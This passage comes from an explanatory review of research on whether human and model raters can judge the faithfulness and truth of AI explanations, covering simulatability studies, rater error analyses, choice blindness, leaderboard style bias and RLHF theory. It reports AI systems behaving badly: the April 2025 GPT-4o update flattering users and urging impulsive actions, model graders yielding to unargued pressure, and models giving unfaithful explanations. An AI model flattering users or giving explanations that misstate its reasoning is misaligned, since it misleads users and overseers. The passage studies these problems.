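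The strangest case is a problem about buying glasses. After 17 sentences, the model wrote "Wait, is that right?" The correct option was the first sentence, "Okay, let's see." Without it, the model moved straight on to the total cost. Levy and colleagues would take this as evidence that models use language very differently from people. The deletion did have a real effect, but it may have been tiny, because with random sampling off, a model always writes its most probable continuation. If the check had a probability of 51% and the next step 49%, a deletion that shifted each by two points would flip the outcome and count as a full dependence. But a deletion that cut a sentence's probability from 95% to 55% would not count as a dependence, because the sentence would still be the most probable one.

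Turning off sampling therefore removes random noise but hides the size of an effect. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on models' explanations of themselves, argues that tests of faithfulness should allow for variation between runs rather than treat a single run as definitive. For the glasses problem, researchers could regenerate the target a hundred times with "Okay, let's see" and a hundred times without it, and compare how often the model checks its work.

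Repetition can cause the opposite problem by hiding a real dependence. If the target depends on a fact that the trace states twice, deleting either statement leaves the other. The test then finds that the target depends on neither, although deleting both would change it. In a problem about sheep, the target multiplies Seattle's 20 sheep by four to get Charleston's. Most participants chose an early sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle. The answer key marks this wrong, but the trace repeats the fact just before the target, and the problem states it too. These participants were right that the target depended on the fact, even if it didn't depend on that particular sentence.

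The problem always stays in view, so it often serves as a backup for sentences that restate it, but it may not for remarks about how to proceed. This probably makes those remarks, which readers pass over, more common in the answer key. But in the sheep problem, the correct answer was "Seattle has 20 sheep", which repeats information from the problem. Levy and colleagues acknowledge that looking for one direct dependence simplifies a network of direct and indirect influences, and that units other than sentences might give different results.

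A comparison with human reasoning would also help. If someone deleted "let me break this down" from a student's notes, readers might be just as bad at predicting the student's next sentence, but that wouldn't mean they had misunderstood the student. The experiment shows that people can't predict from a trace how its wording would change after an edit. This is a good reason not to ask raters which sentence "led to" another, but it is much weaker evidence that people misunderstand why a model gave its final answer.

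Earlier tests looked at the model's final answer and didn't use raters. Agarwal and colleagues describe two by Lanham and colleagues (2023), who either cut a model's reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't rely on the reasoning to reach it.

### Predicting a model's answers to changed questions

People can help test whether an explanation is faithful if they have to commit to a prediction. An explanation usually implies something about how the model would answer other questions, so people can predict those answers and researchers can check the predictions by asking the model. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) was the first paper to apply this idea, called *counterfactual simulatability*, to explanations in ordinary language.

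In the paper's main example, GPT-4 said it is hard to get a BLT (a bacon sandwich) in Casablanca, explaining that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people don't commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is hard to find there too, but it said the opposite. The explanation was coherent and factually correct, so a rater would have had no reason to mark it down, yet it gave readers the wrong idea of how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

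A language model first writes new questions related to the explanation. People then decide what answer, if any, the explanation implies for each question. Finally, the researchers ask the model that gave the explanation the same questions. *Precision* is the share of its answers that match people's predictions, excluding questions for which the explanation implies no answer. Chen and colleagues also measured *generality*, which is higher when the explanation covers a more varied set of questions.

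On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for explanations by GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for those by GPT-4. Precision was similar whether the model wrote the explanation before or after its answer. Paid annotators who had passed a qualifying exam made the predictions. For a second task, picking the better of two responses, GPT-4 made the predictions instead.

As a check, the researchers took only questions that a model had answered correctly and made it explain the answer it had *not* chosen. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the measure can detect an explanation that doesn't fit the model's behaviour.

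Chen and colleagues also asked people to rate the explanations' plausibility, based on factual correctness and logical coherence. The ratings had almost no correlation with precision (0.012 by one measure and 0.021 by another). The researchers conclude that training models to write explanations people approve of may not make the explanations a better guide to how the models behave.

The researchers argue that noise can't explain the correlation of only 0.02 between plausibility ratings and precision, because different people's plausibility ratings correlated at about 0.38. But that figure reflects only the noise in the ratings, and the precision estimates are noisy too. The researchers generated ten new questions per explanation, and the explanation implied an answer to slightly under 60% of them. If an explanation's true precision is 80%, an estimate based on about six questions has a standard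 error of about 16 percentage points. The true correlation could therefore be higher than 0.02, but it would have to be much higher for plausibility ratings to be a useful substitute for precision.

### Whether explanations improve people's predictions

A precision of 80% doesn't show that the explanation helped, because people might have predicted just as well without it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared predictions made with and without explanations. Its 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and predicted GPT-4's answer to a changed version of the question. They then did this again with GPT-4's explanation.

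Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be chance. Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Looking a second time may account for some of the increase in confidence, since no group looked twice without an explanation. Still, on this evidence, explanations made people much more confident that they could predict the model but hardly improved their predictions.

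The volunteers' comments give some idea why. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also settled the new question, but not when the new question changed a condition they hadn't addressed. Sometimes a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. One participant reasoned that GPT-4 would call police officers' work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs.

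Hong and Roth ran the same test with language models as the predictors, and the gains were far larger, at about 15 percentage points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These averages also cover explanations by two other models, and the predictor models could apparently decline to answer, while people had to guess. The models were poor substitutes for people, since on the questions people had answered, a model's yes/no predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for coin flips. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people nearly as well as people agreed with each other, but their annotators followed strict rules about what an explanation implied.

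This matters for interpreting newer work, most of which has no human participants. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that, for every model tested, the model's explanations helped other models predict its behaviour, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. For the best models, explanations corrected about a third of the wrong predictions. This is good evidence that the explanations contain information about the models, but it doesn't show that a human rater could extract that information.

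### Which kinds of explanation help a model judge

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared several types of explanation. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and the judge, again a model (GPT-5-mini), predicted their answers to a different question about the same passage. Some explanations were the models' own. Others came from altering parts of the passage to find which part most affected the answer, then inserting that part into a fixed template such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences".

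The table shows how many percentage points each type added to the share of answers that the judge predicted exactly.

| Explanation | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning written before the answer | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Most influential sentence and words, in a template | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Explanation written after the answer | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
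| Influential parts, rewritten fluently by a model | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

Fluency didn't make the explanations more useful. The stilted template with a whole sentence was several times as useful as either the fluent rewriting or the models' own after-the-fact explanations, the kind chatbot users usually get when they ask "why?". A second judge, DeepSeek-R1, produced a similar pattern for the Llama explanations. Hong and Roth leave open how closely such judges' results match human understanding, and their own study with volunteers gives reason to doubt that the match is close.

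Reasoning written before the answer scores best, but most of its benefit seems not to be specific to the model that wrote it. When the judge used Llama's reasoning to predict the other models' answers, it still gained 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 for Llama itself. About three quarters of the benefit therefore seems to come from information about the passage, which helps to predict any competent model. A high simulatability score can mean that an explanation is a good guide to the task, so researchers need a comparison like this one to find out how much it reveals about the model.

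### Trust in deliberately false explanations

On most rating forms, raters judge whether an answer is good or whether they trust it, and don't make predictions. Sharma, Siu and colleagues (2024), in *Why Would You Suggest That?*, had 99 people imagine they were reporters choosing a headline with an AI assistant's help. GPT-3.5 suggested headlines with various kinds of explanation. In some cases, the researchers had instructed it to give a false explanation of its reasoning.

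When people rated each response separately, the type of explanation did not significantly affect how much they trusted the assistant. They ranked the false explanations lower when they saw responses side by side. Sharma and colleagues conclude that people can identify misleading explanations only when they can compare responses.

The separate ratings may have been too coarse. Most people agreed with every statement about every response, and their ratings didn't distinguish between responses with and without an explanation either. More fundamentally, the ranking result depends on Sharma and colleagues' assumption that the ordinary explanations were faithful, which they acknowledge may be wrong. GPT-3.5 may have been unable to give an accurate account of its own reasoning. The false explanations also had other visible faults. Some justified a headline by referring to randomly chosen articles,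 for example. People may have ranked the false explanations lower because they were less plausible, rather than because they could detect unfaithfulness.

### Ratings that can bear on faithfulness

When raters see only a model's text, their ratings of trust, clarity, helpfulness or "good justification" measure the explanation's plausibility. The same is true when they choose between two explanations. Raters can't confirm from the text alone that an explanation is faithful, though they can occasionally rule one out. For example, if a model answers that bubbles grow but its explanation argues that they shrink, the explanation can't be the whole reason for the answer.

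Raters can provide evidence about faithfulness by predicting what the model will do. For the bubble quiz, a rater would read that the model chose "grow" because pressure falls towards the surface, then predict its answer when the options swap places or when the diver is descending. Researchers would compare these predictions with the model's actual answers, so the score wouldn't depend on how convincing the rater found the explanation. Other raters should predict answers to the same questions, some without an explanation and some with one from a different model. Otherwise, a good score might reflect only the raters' knowledge of physics.

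Such a test covers only the changes that someone thought to try. An explanation could correctly predict the model's answers about divers but not about balloons. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which used automatic consistency checks instead of raters, found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task. A developer who found a model's explanations reliable for one kind of question would have to test them again for another kind.

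## Annotation records and live feedback: what human preferences contain

Stored feedback rarely includes whether an answer was true or why a rater preferred it, so researchers have to work out afterwards what influenced the raters. They have asked other people to check the same outputs for errors and compared large numbers of votes with features of the text, such as its length.

### Which errors lower a rating

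Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) made an early attempt in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They used 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, four fifths written by language models and the rest by people. One group of raters on Prolific gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error, such as refusing a reasonable request, getting facts wrong, or misrepresenting information in the request (which the paper calls inconsistency).

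The researchers then fitted a regression that predicts the overall score from the errors:

overall score ≈ score with no errors − (w₁ × error 1) − … − (w₁₀ × error 10)

Each weight w is the expected drop in the score when a text contains that error. The method, Lasso, sets the weights of poor predictors to zero. Six errors kept nonzero weights. Refusal had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistency had much smaller ones. The other errors were so rare in these texts that little can be concluded from their zero weights.

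Raters may not mind false statements much, or they may not notice them. The regression can't separate these possibilities because its error marks came from other raters, not from a verified key. Random mistakes in marking a type of error shrink that type's weight, and raters agreed less about factual errors than about any other kind. Nearly everyone recognizes a refusal, so its weight would shrink least. Whether raters miss false statements or don't much mind them, a developer who has only the overall score learns little about factual accuracy.

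Asking about each error separately didn't fully solve the problem. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that the model had written for a different request. These responses were off topic but no more likely to be false, and raters were instructed to judge facts regardless of the request. They still reported more factual errors and self-contradictions in these responses. The researchers suspect that people form a first impression and then judge each error in light of it. Looking for errors also influenced the overall scores people gave afterward, making the scores track those errors more closely.

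### Error reports and confident wording

In a second experiment with 1,500 outputs, hidden instructions made models write cautiously, assertively, in simple language or in complex language. Raters again marked errors, and the researchers checked a subset of 300 themselves. The rates below exclude refusals.

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: raters | Inconsistency: researchers |
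|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write cautiously | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Write assertively | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Use simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Use complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

Raters reported more than half as many factual errors as the researchers did when the text was cautious, but less than a tenth as many when it was assertive. Complex language had little effect on how many errors they reported.

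The researchers' own percentages correspond to only about 50 or 60 texts per row (6 of 48 for cautious texts and 14 of 57 for assertive ones), so assertive texts may not really have contained more errors. The evidence is firmer that raters reported factual errors about two thirds less often in assertive texts than in cautious ones, with no sign that the errors were rarer.

Individual raters may have caught more errors than the table shows, because Hosking and colleagues combined four raters' marks by majority and counted a tie as half an error, apparently in both experiments. If each rater independently caught 30% of the errors, the combined record would show only about 22%.

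The raters were told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They earned £0.60 per pair of responses, and median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair probably took less than three minutes, which is little time to check two texts for seven kinds of error.

Assertive texts also got higher overall quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that they can't tell which way the influence runs, since raters may also perceive good answers as more assertive.

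### Later studies of what people prefer

Li, Ganti and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They took 1,367 maths and logic questions from the Arena leaderboard and 80 from MT-Bench, another set of human comparisons. They scored the step-by-step answers on 12 attributes, mostly using language models. Correctness, plausibility and completeness were among the best predictors of which answer people had preferred.

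Truth may count for more in maths because two answers often end in different numbers, and the person who asked may know which is right. A product description has nothing so obvious to check. But the result doesn't show that people checked the steps, and an answer that sounds right to a person may also get a high correctness score from the model. When three of the researchers scored a sample by hand, correctness was the top predictor for MT-Bench but came fourth for Arena, behind completeness, plausibility and arithmetic.

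Other studies are closer to the 2023 findings. Hosking and colleagues cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which 52% of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions contained errors, yet people preferred its answers to human ones 39% of the time. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers and experts compare deliberately flawed answers, and report a worrying bias in how they rated answers with factual errors.

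### How much agreement between raters reveals

Anthropic's HH-RLHF, one of the best-known datasets of its kind, is public and contains about 160,000 comparisons. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites an agreement rate of about 63% between Anthropic's researchers and its annotators. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels 56% of the time.

If every comparison had a right answer, 63% agreement would mean that the two sides averaged at most 81.5% accuracy. The average could be as low as 18.5% if both were wrong whenever they agreed. If both sides were equally accurate and made independent mistakes, each would be right about 75% of the time. Wu infers 10–15% "baseline noise" from the same 63% agreement, which seems too low, since equal accuracy and independent mistakes would give an error rate of about 25%.

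Many comparisons in the dataset have no right answer. Wu cites research by Zhang and colleagues (2025), who found that annotators' preferences diverged on more than 30% of examples, for systematic reasons and not just because of random noise. Two raters who both know why a diver's bubbles grow might still disagree about an explanation because one wants a short answer and the other wants the gas law. Disagreement is a good reason to recheck a comparison, but it doesn't show whether anyone made a mistake or who did.

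High agreement can be just as uninformative. Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, a statistic on which 1 is perfect. They report 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, and describe this range as good. But AC1 can be high when one verdict is rare. Two raters who each flagged 16% of texts at random would also score 0.64. If four such raters decided by majority, they would report factual errors in about 7% of texts, close to the 6% that the real raters reported in the first experiment. The real raters' marks varied with tone and relevance, so they weren't flagging at random, but their level of agreement is not evidence that they were finding errors.

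### Secretly swapped choices

Wu's main experiment tested whether raters notice when someone reverses their choice. Psychologists use the term *choice blindness* for the failure to notice such a reversal. In a 2005 study by Johansson and colleagues, people chose the more attractive of two faces and failed to detect 87% of the secret swaps to the other face.

Wu recruited 50 people through Prolific. Each picked the better answer in 20 pairs of short chatbot answers from HH-RLHF. For half of the pairs, participants then saw a new page with only one answer, under a heading stating that they had chosen it, and were asked to write a reason. On four of these pages, the answer was the one the participant had rejected.

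Participants reported only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 participants reported none. Language models then classified the written reasons by which answer each one matched, with some manual checking.

| Participant's written reason | Swaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reported the swap | 18 | 9% |
| Matched the answer they had originally chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Matched the answer they had rejected | 42 | 21% |
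| Too vague to match either, such as "Good response. I like it" | 71 | 35.5% |

The 91% figure overstates how often people adopted the other answer, because in about a third of cases they defended their original choice even though the page showed a different one. Some people also noticed more than they reported. Nine participants who had reported no swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. They may have assumed the website had a fault and carried on.

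One swap involved the question of why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose an answer explaining that people had associated the Devil with Venus, a bright "star" in the morning sky. The page then showed the rejected answer, which called Lucifer a planet and the brightest object in the night sky after the moon and the sun. This answer gave no reason for the name, but the participant praised it as "specific and accurate".

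This is an example of someone justifying an answer without checking it, but the experiment tests memory for a choice. A rater could correctly prefer the true explanation of the diver's bubbles and forget a moment later which one it was, or prefer the false one and remember it perfectly. Ordinary rating projects save the original click and don't swap answers, so an unnoticed swap doesn't correspond to a wrong label in real data. The paper is a single-author preprint with a small sample, and no one has yet shown that professional annotators would do the same.

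### The same test on model graders

Wu tested 15 language models with a similar procedure and 200 pairs each. After a model chose an answer and gave its reasons, the next message calmly said it had made the opposite choice. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4% and 33% of the time.

The models had an advantage over people because their earlier choice was still in their context. So Wu repeated the test with the reasons removed, leaving only the label of the chosen answer. DeepSeek-R1's rate of accepting misattributions rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. Acceptance rose significantly in only four of the 15 models, and six still detected nearly every misattribution, although the paper's abstract presents the increase as a general result.

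Pressure had a larger effect. When the message stated the model's choice correctly but added that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median acceptance rate was 91%, even though the message offered no argument. This median covers 13 models because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others. The weakness would matter most where a user or another model can argue with the grader, since graders normally judge text without anyone challenging them.

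### Reward models trained on swapped labels

For the last part of the study, Wu trained reward models on HH-RLHF after randomly reversing some of the labels. One was DeBERTa, with 86 million parameters, and the other was Gemma, with 2 billion. Wu measured two things on comparisons with intact labels:

- *Pairwise accuracy* is how often the model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
- *Reward margin* is the average gap between the two scores.

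The margin halved when about 16% of labels were wrong for DeBERTa and 33% for Gemma. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed, 2.5 points with 20% and 4.5 points with 30%, so a developer who monitored only accuracy could easily miss this much damage.

If 70 of 100 raters prefer one answer and someone reverses 16% of the labels at random, about 64 labels still favour that answer. The score gap shrinks, but the same answer stays ahead, so accuracy doesn't change. If every gap shrank in proportion, the ranking of answers would stay the same, and a developer could restore the margin by multiplying all the scores by the same number.

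However, the gaps did not all shrink in proportion. DeBERTa changed its preference on 11% of test comparisons when 10% of labels were reversed, and on 20% when 30% were reversed. It also relied more on answer length as more labels were reversed, with the correlation between length and score rising from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed.

To see whether this affects the answers people would receive, Wu had a language model write 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and each reward model selected the answer it scored highest. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored all the selected answers. The gain over a random answer was 0.335 points for that model's own selections and roughly zero for those of a model trained with half the labels reversed. The latter result was expected because reversing half the labels at random makes them random. The top scores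 from the damaged reward models still rose steadily as the number of available answers increased, so the problem could not be detected from those scores.

The judge in this test was trained on the original HH-RLHF labels, so the test measures how well the picks match those preferences, not whether the answers are true. Wu also found that reversing the 30% of labels with the smallest margins did far more damage than reversing the 30% with the largest. Wu argues that people are most likely to lose track of their choice on close calls like these, but the evidence for this comes from the language models, not the 50 participants.

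Random reversals are a mild test because systematic errors can reverse a preference instead of just weakening it. Errors in real data can also go unnoticed for a long time. Wu mentions a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, that people found only by inspecting the data months after release. Fixing the bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples.

### Feedback from users and the GPT-4o update

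Unlike the paid participants in these studies, users who rate a chatbot's answers while using it choose their own questions and care about the answers. But no one trains them, and those who click a rating button may not be typical. Someone who asks why a diver's bubbles grow probably doesn't know the reason, so the people who see an explanation may be among the least able to check it.

OpenAI relied partly on such users when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The company began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the new model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

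The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI considers this signal often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it believes that the update's changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that user feedback probably made the problem worse by favouring agreeable answers. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

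Before the launch, OpenAI gave the model to a small number of users, and their clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage suggested that they liked it. Automated evaluations also looked good, though none of those used to approve a launch tested for sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", and some were concerned about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because users had responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

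In this case, experts' vague worry was a better guide than measurements from many more users. Thumbs data may not have been the only cause of the problem, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI called its diagnosis an early assessment and published no figures that would separate the effects. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thinks using thumbs-up data at all is risky because no one understands all the ways it can go wrong.

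OpenAI's accounts discuss agreement and flattery but don't report whether the updated model gave more false explanations. An increase is plausible, because users who suggest a wrong cause may reward a chatbot for confirming it. A test would need questions in which users propose both true and false causes, and would have to record the accuracy of the answers separately from users' feedback clicks.

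### Style and substance in leaderboard votes

Visitors to Arena (for a time called LMArena) learn which models they are comparing only after they vote, according to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026). This makes it hard for a model's reputation to influence the vote.

Style can. In LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), the organisation that then ran the site added style to the Bradley-Terry formula:

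log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (style difference)

The style difference covers length, lists, headers and bold text. For length, it is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their combined length, so 20 extra words count for more when the answers are short. LMSYS then scaled the features to make their coefficients γ comparable. The coefficient was 0.249 for length and between 0.019 and 0.031 for the three formatting features.

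If LMSYS scaled the features in standard deviations, as is usual, an answer one standard deviation longer than that of an equally strong model would win about 56% of decisive votes. Someone with a d′ of 0.2, about what people in the exam experiment achieved without explanations, would also pick the right answer over a wrong one 56% of the time. Such a voter could therefore be as likely to choose a moderately longer wrong answer as the right one.

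Controlling for style changed the rankings considerably. Grok-2-mini fell from 6th to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Other operators make similar corrections; Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), for example, describes a leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

The length-corrected ranking isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because long answers may be better. LMSYS notes, for example, that a step-by-step explanation could make an answer to a reasoning question both longer and more accurate. This is a particular problem for causal claims. "The bubbles grow because pressure falls towards the surface" is longer than "the bubbles grow", so penalising its length would partly penalise giving the reason.

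Tone has a smaller effect than length. LMArena's follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, used a language model to classify each answer's tone. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but much of that advantage probably came from other differences. Once the regression controlled for the models and other style features, the coefficients for tone were far smaller than the one for length (0.029 for very positive and 0.238 for length). Arena suggests that visitors may find neutral answers disengaged, especially in creative tasks.

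None of these analyses checks whether the winning answers were correct. Surge AI, a company that sells human-labelled data, reports that it reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. In one case, the winning answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, which has nearly twice the area. In another, the winning answer misplaced a line in *The Wizard of Oz*.

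These examples show that voters sometimes choose false answers, but the 52% is not a factual error rate. Many of the prompts have no correct answer, and Surge AI does not say how it chose or judged the votes. It also has a commercial interest in showing the failings of unpaid voters. LMArena's regression does not support Surge AI's claim that emojis boost a model's ranking, since the coefficient for emojis was slightly negative (−0.004).

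Surge AI also claims, without giving data, that visitors skim for two seconds and then vote. Some votes are certainly too fast. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes a similar site that counted a vote only if the visitor had taken long enough to read both answers. After this and other checks, the site kept 1,291 of 1,685 votes, or 77%.

A few bad votes can matter at the top of a leaderboard. The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns* reports that researchers changed which model ranked first by removing two of 57,477 votes. Two nearly equal models can easily trade places, so this doesn't make the whole ranking arbitrary. Votes largely reflect ability. In a working paper on LMArena data, Caoui estimates that improvements in model intelligence account for 61% of the average user's gain from newer models, and 71% for coding.

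### Causal claims in the voting record

Almost none of this evidence isolates causal claims. Hosking and colleagues studied summaries, product descriptions and instructions, and counted any false statement, causal or not, as a factual error. Li and colleagues studied maths and logic, where steps follow from one another by rule rather than by cause and effect. The leaderboard's coefficients combine "why" questions with requests for poems and code.

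Factual claims of any kind may be fairly rare in ordinary conversations. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) checked 50 conversations and found that most concerned recommendations, emotional questions or opinions. Only 12 responses contained factual claims, and nine had at least one error, most of them plausible. In two cases, the user picked the option with the most mistakes. Another user dismissed accurate answers about COVID vaccine safety as propaganda. The sample is too small to estimate an error rate, but it suggests why an overall preference score would contain little information about causes.

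*Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) comes closest to separating them. It compared people's judgments on Arena with those of seven model graders, and included "causal markers" among the features that might explain the differences. The markers had no significant effect for any grader, whereas length did for all seven. But the comparison measures how people and models differ, so it doesn't show whether either group likes causal language. A count of such markers also wouldn't distinguish between the true and false explanations of the diver's bubbles.

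Researchers could study causal claims directly with existing data. LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data* announced the release of 140,000 conversations from April to July 2025. Experts who hadn't seen the votes could mark the effect, the reason and the link in each answer to a "why" question as true or false. About 800 pairs of answers in which exactly one explanation is true would usually be enough to tell whether voters pick the true one 55% of the time or only half the time. Separating the influence of truth from that of length and tone would require a larger sample.

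## Theory and training experiments: how raters' errors reach the model

Even if raters choose a false explanation only slightly more often than a true one, the effect on a model can be large, because training shifts all of the model's answers towards whatever scored well. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when this happens for one kind of error, agreeing with a user's false belief. Its theory assumes unlimited data and training that always reaches its ideal result. Experiments with real models are less clear-cut, and researchers disagree about what the best-known one shows.

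### How training reweights answers

In RLHF, a number called β sets the balance between a high reward score and staying close to the model's earlier behaviour. A higher β puts more weight on the score. For any prompt, the best possible compromise changes the probability of each answer y like this:

new probability of y = old probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

Here r(y) is the answer's reward score, and Z makes the new probabilities add up to 1. If one answer scores a point higher than another and β is 2, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring answer relative to the other by e², or about 7.4. An answer that had zero probability before training still has zero probability afterward.

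The share of answers with a particular trait changes too. Let g(y) be 1 for answers that have the trait and 0 for answers that don't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

new share − old share = Cov(g(y), exp(β × r(y))) / Z

where Cov is the covariance across the model's original answers, a measure of how far two quantities rise and fall together. A trait therefore spreads if the answers that have it also tend to get high rewards. Raters don't have to like the trait itself. If a model's false explanations happen to be longer than its true ones, and raters like length, training on their preferences can make false explanations more common.

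For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, the result becomes a comparison of two groups:

new share − old share = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the old share of answers with the trait, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(β × r(y)) among answers with and without it. The trait spreads if m₁ is larger than m₀. When β is small, this means that answers with the trait have the higher average reward. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when nearly all answers are of one kind, so a model that almost always gives the right explanation will change little.

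### From comparisons to a reward gap

Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in reward back to the raters. Only comparisons between an answer that agrees with the user and one that doesn't can create this difference. For these comparisons, they take P, the chance that raters prefer the agreeing answer, and average the log-odds, ln(P/(1 − P)). If the Bradley-Terry formula describes the raters' preferences exactly, agreeing answers get a higher average reward whenever the average log-odds is positive. If the formula fits only roughly, the average log-odds has to exceed an error margin.

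Averaging log-odds gives lopsided comparisons extra weight. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer to the correction 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. They prefer the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds of preferring it is −0.09, which slightly favours the correction.

The paper applies its analysis to agreement with a user's false belief. If a user asks, "Do a diver's bubbles grow because pressure increases towards the surface?", the results cover a chatbot that says yes. If the user only asks why the bubbles grow, they have expressed no belief to agree with, so a mistake in the answer does not meet the paper's definition of sycophancy. Applying the theory to plausible false explanations therefore goes beyond the paper. The algebra of reweighting holds for any trait, but the paper gives no evidence on whether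 raters prefer a false reason that the user did not suggest.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement because they like answers that feel supportive, or because they share the user's misconception. If the second reason matters a lot, the bias should be worst when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, as chatbot users and leaderboard visitors do. The paper doesn't test this conjecture. It would probably extend to explanations, since a user who already has a wrong idea of why something happens is likely to approve of an answer that repeats it.

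### Systematic and random errors

Suppose a model gives a false explanation of the diver's bubbles 30% of the time, and raters prefer the false explanation in about 62% of pairs, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.5 in its favour. At β = 2, training multiplies the odds of a false explanation by exp(2 × 0.5), or about 2.7, which raises the false share from 30% to 54%. At β = 4, the share reaches 76%.

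Now suppose raters recognise the true explanation in 60% of pairs and guess in the rest. Half of the guesses are right, so the true explanation wins 80% of the time. This gives a reward gap of 1.39 in its favour, and at β = 2 the false share falls to about 3%.

| Raters' behaviour | False explanation wins | Reward gap (false − true) | False share at β = 2 | False share at β = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
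| Lean towards the false explanation | 62% | 0.5 | 54% | 76% |
| Guess on every pair | 50% | 0 | 30% | 30% |
| Right on 20% of pairs, guess on the rest | 40% | −0.41 | 16% | 8% |
| Right on 60% of pairs, guess on the rest | 20% | −1.39 | 3% | 0.2% |

Even raters who guess on four out of five pairs push the model in the right direction. Random errors shrink the reward gap, much as randomly reversed labels did in Wu's experiment, but they don't change its sign. A developer could make up for the smaller gap by raising β, but this would also strengthen the effect of the raters' taste for length or confidence. If raters tend to prefer the false explanation, raising β makes the model worse.

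Raters with the same overall accuracy can make different kinds of errors. For example, two groups might both pick the true explanation 80% of the time. The first group is 80% accurate on every question, while the second is 95% accurate on three quarters of the questions and 35% accurate on the rest, where a misconception is common. If 30% of the model's explanations for every question are false at the start, training at β = 2 reduces that to 3% overall with the first group and 15% with the second. Raising β to 4 lowers the first group's figure to 0.2% but raises the second's to 21%. Nearly all of the second model's false explanations are about the questions on which raters share the misconception, so the raters are unlikely to find them.

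This calculation assumes that the reward model learns the gap for each question separately. A real reward model generalises across questions, so good judgments on easy questions might improve its scores on hard ones, or a bias on some questions might affect its scores on others.

Raters can also prefer the truth on average and still make a model less truthful. Suppose that true explanations all score 0.5 and most false ones score 0, so raters pick a typical false explanation over a true one only 38% of the time. But one false explanation in 20 is convincing enough to score 3, and raters pick it over a true one 92% of the time. Overall, raters choose the true explanation in 60% of comparisons.

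| β | False share (30% before training) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 28% |
| 1 | 34% |
| 2 | 77% |

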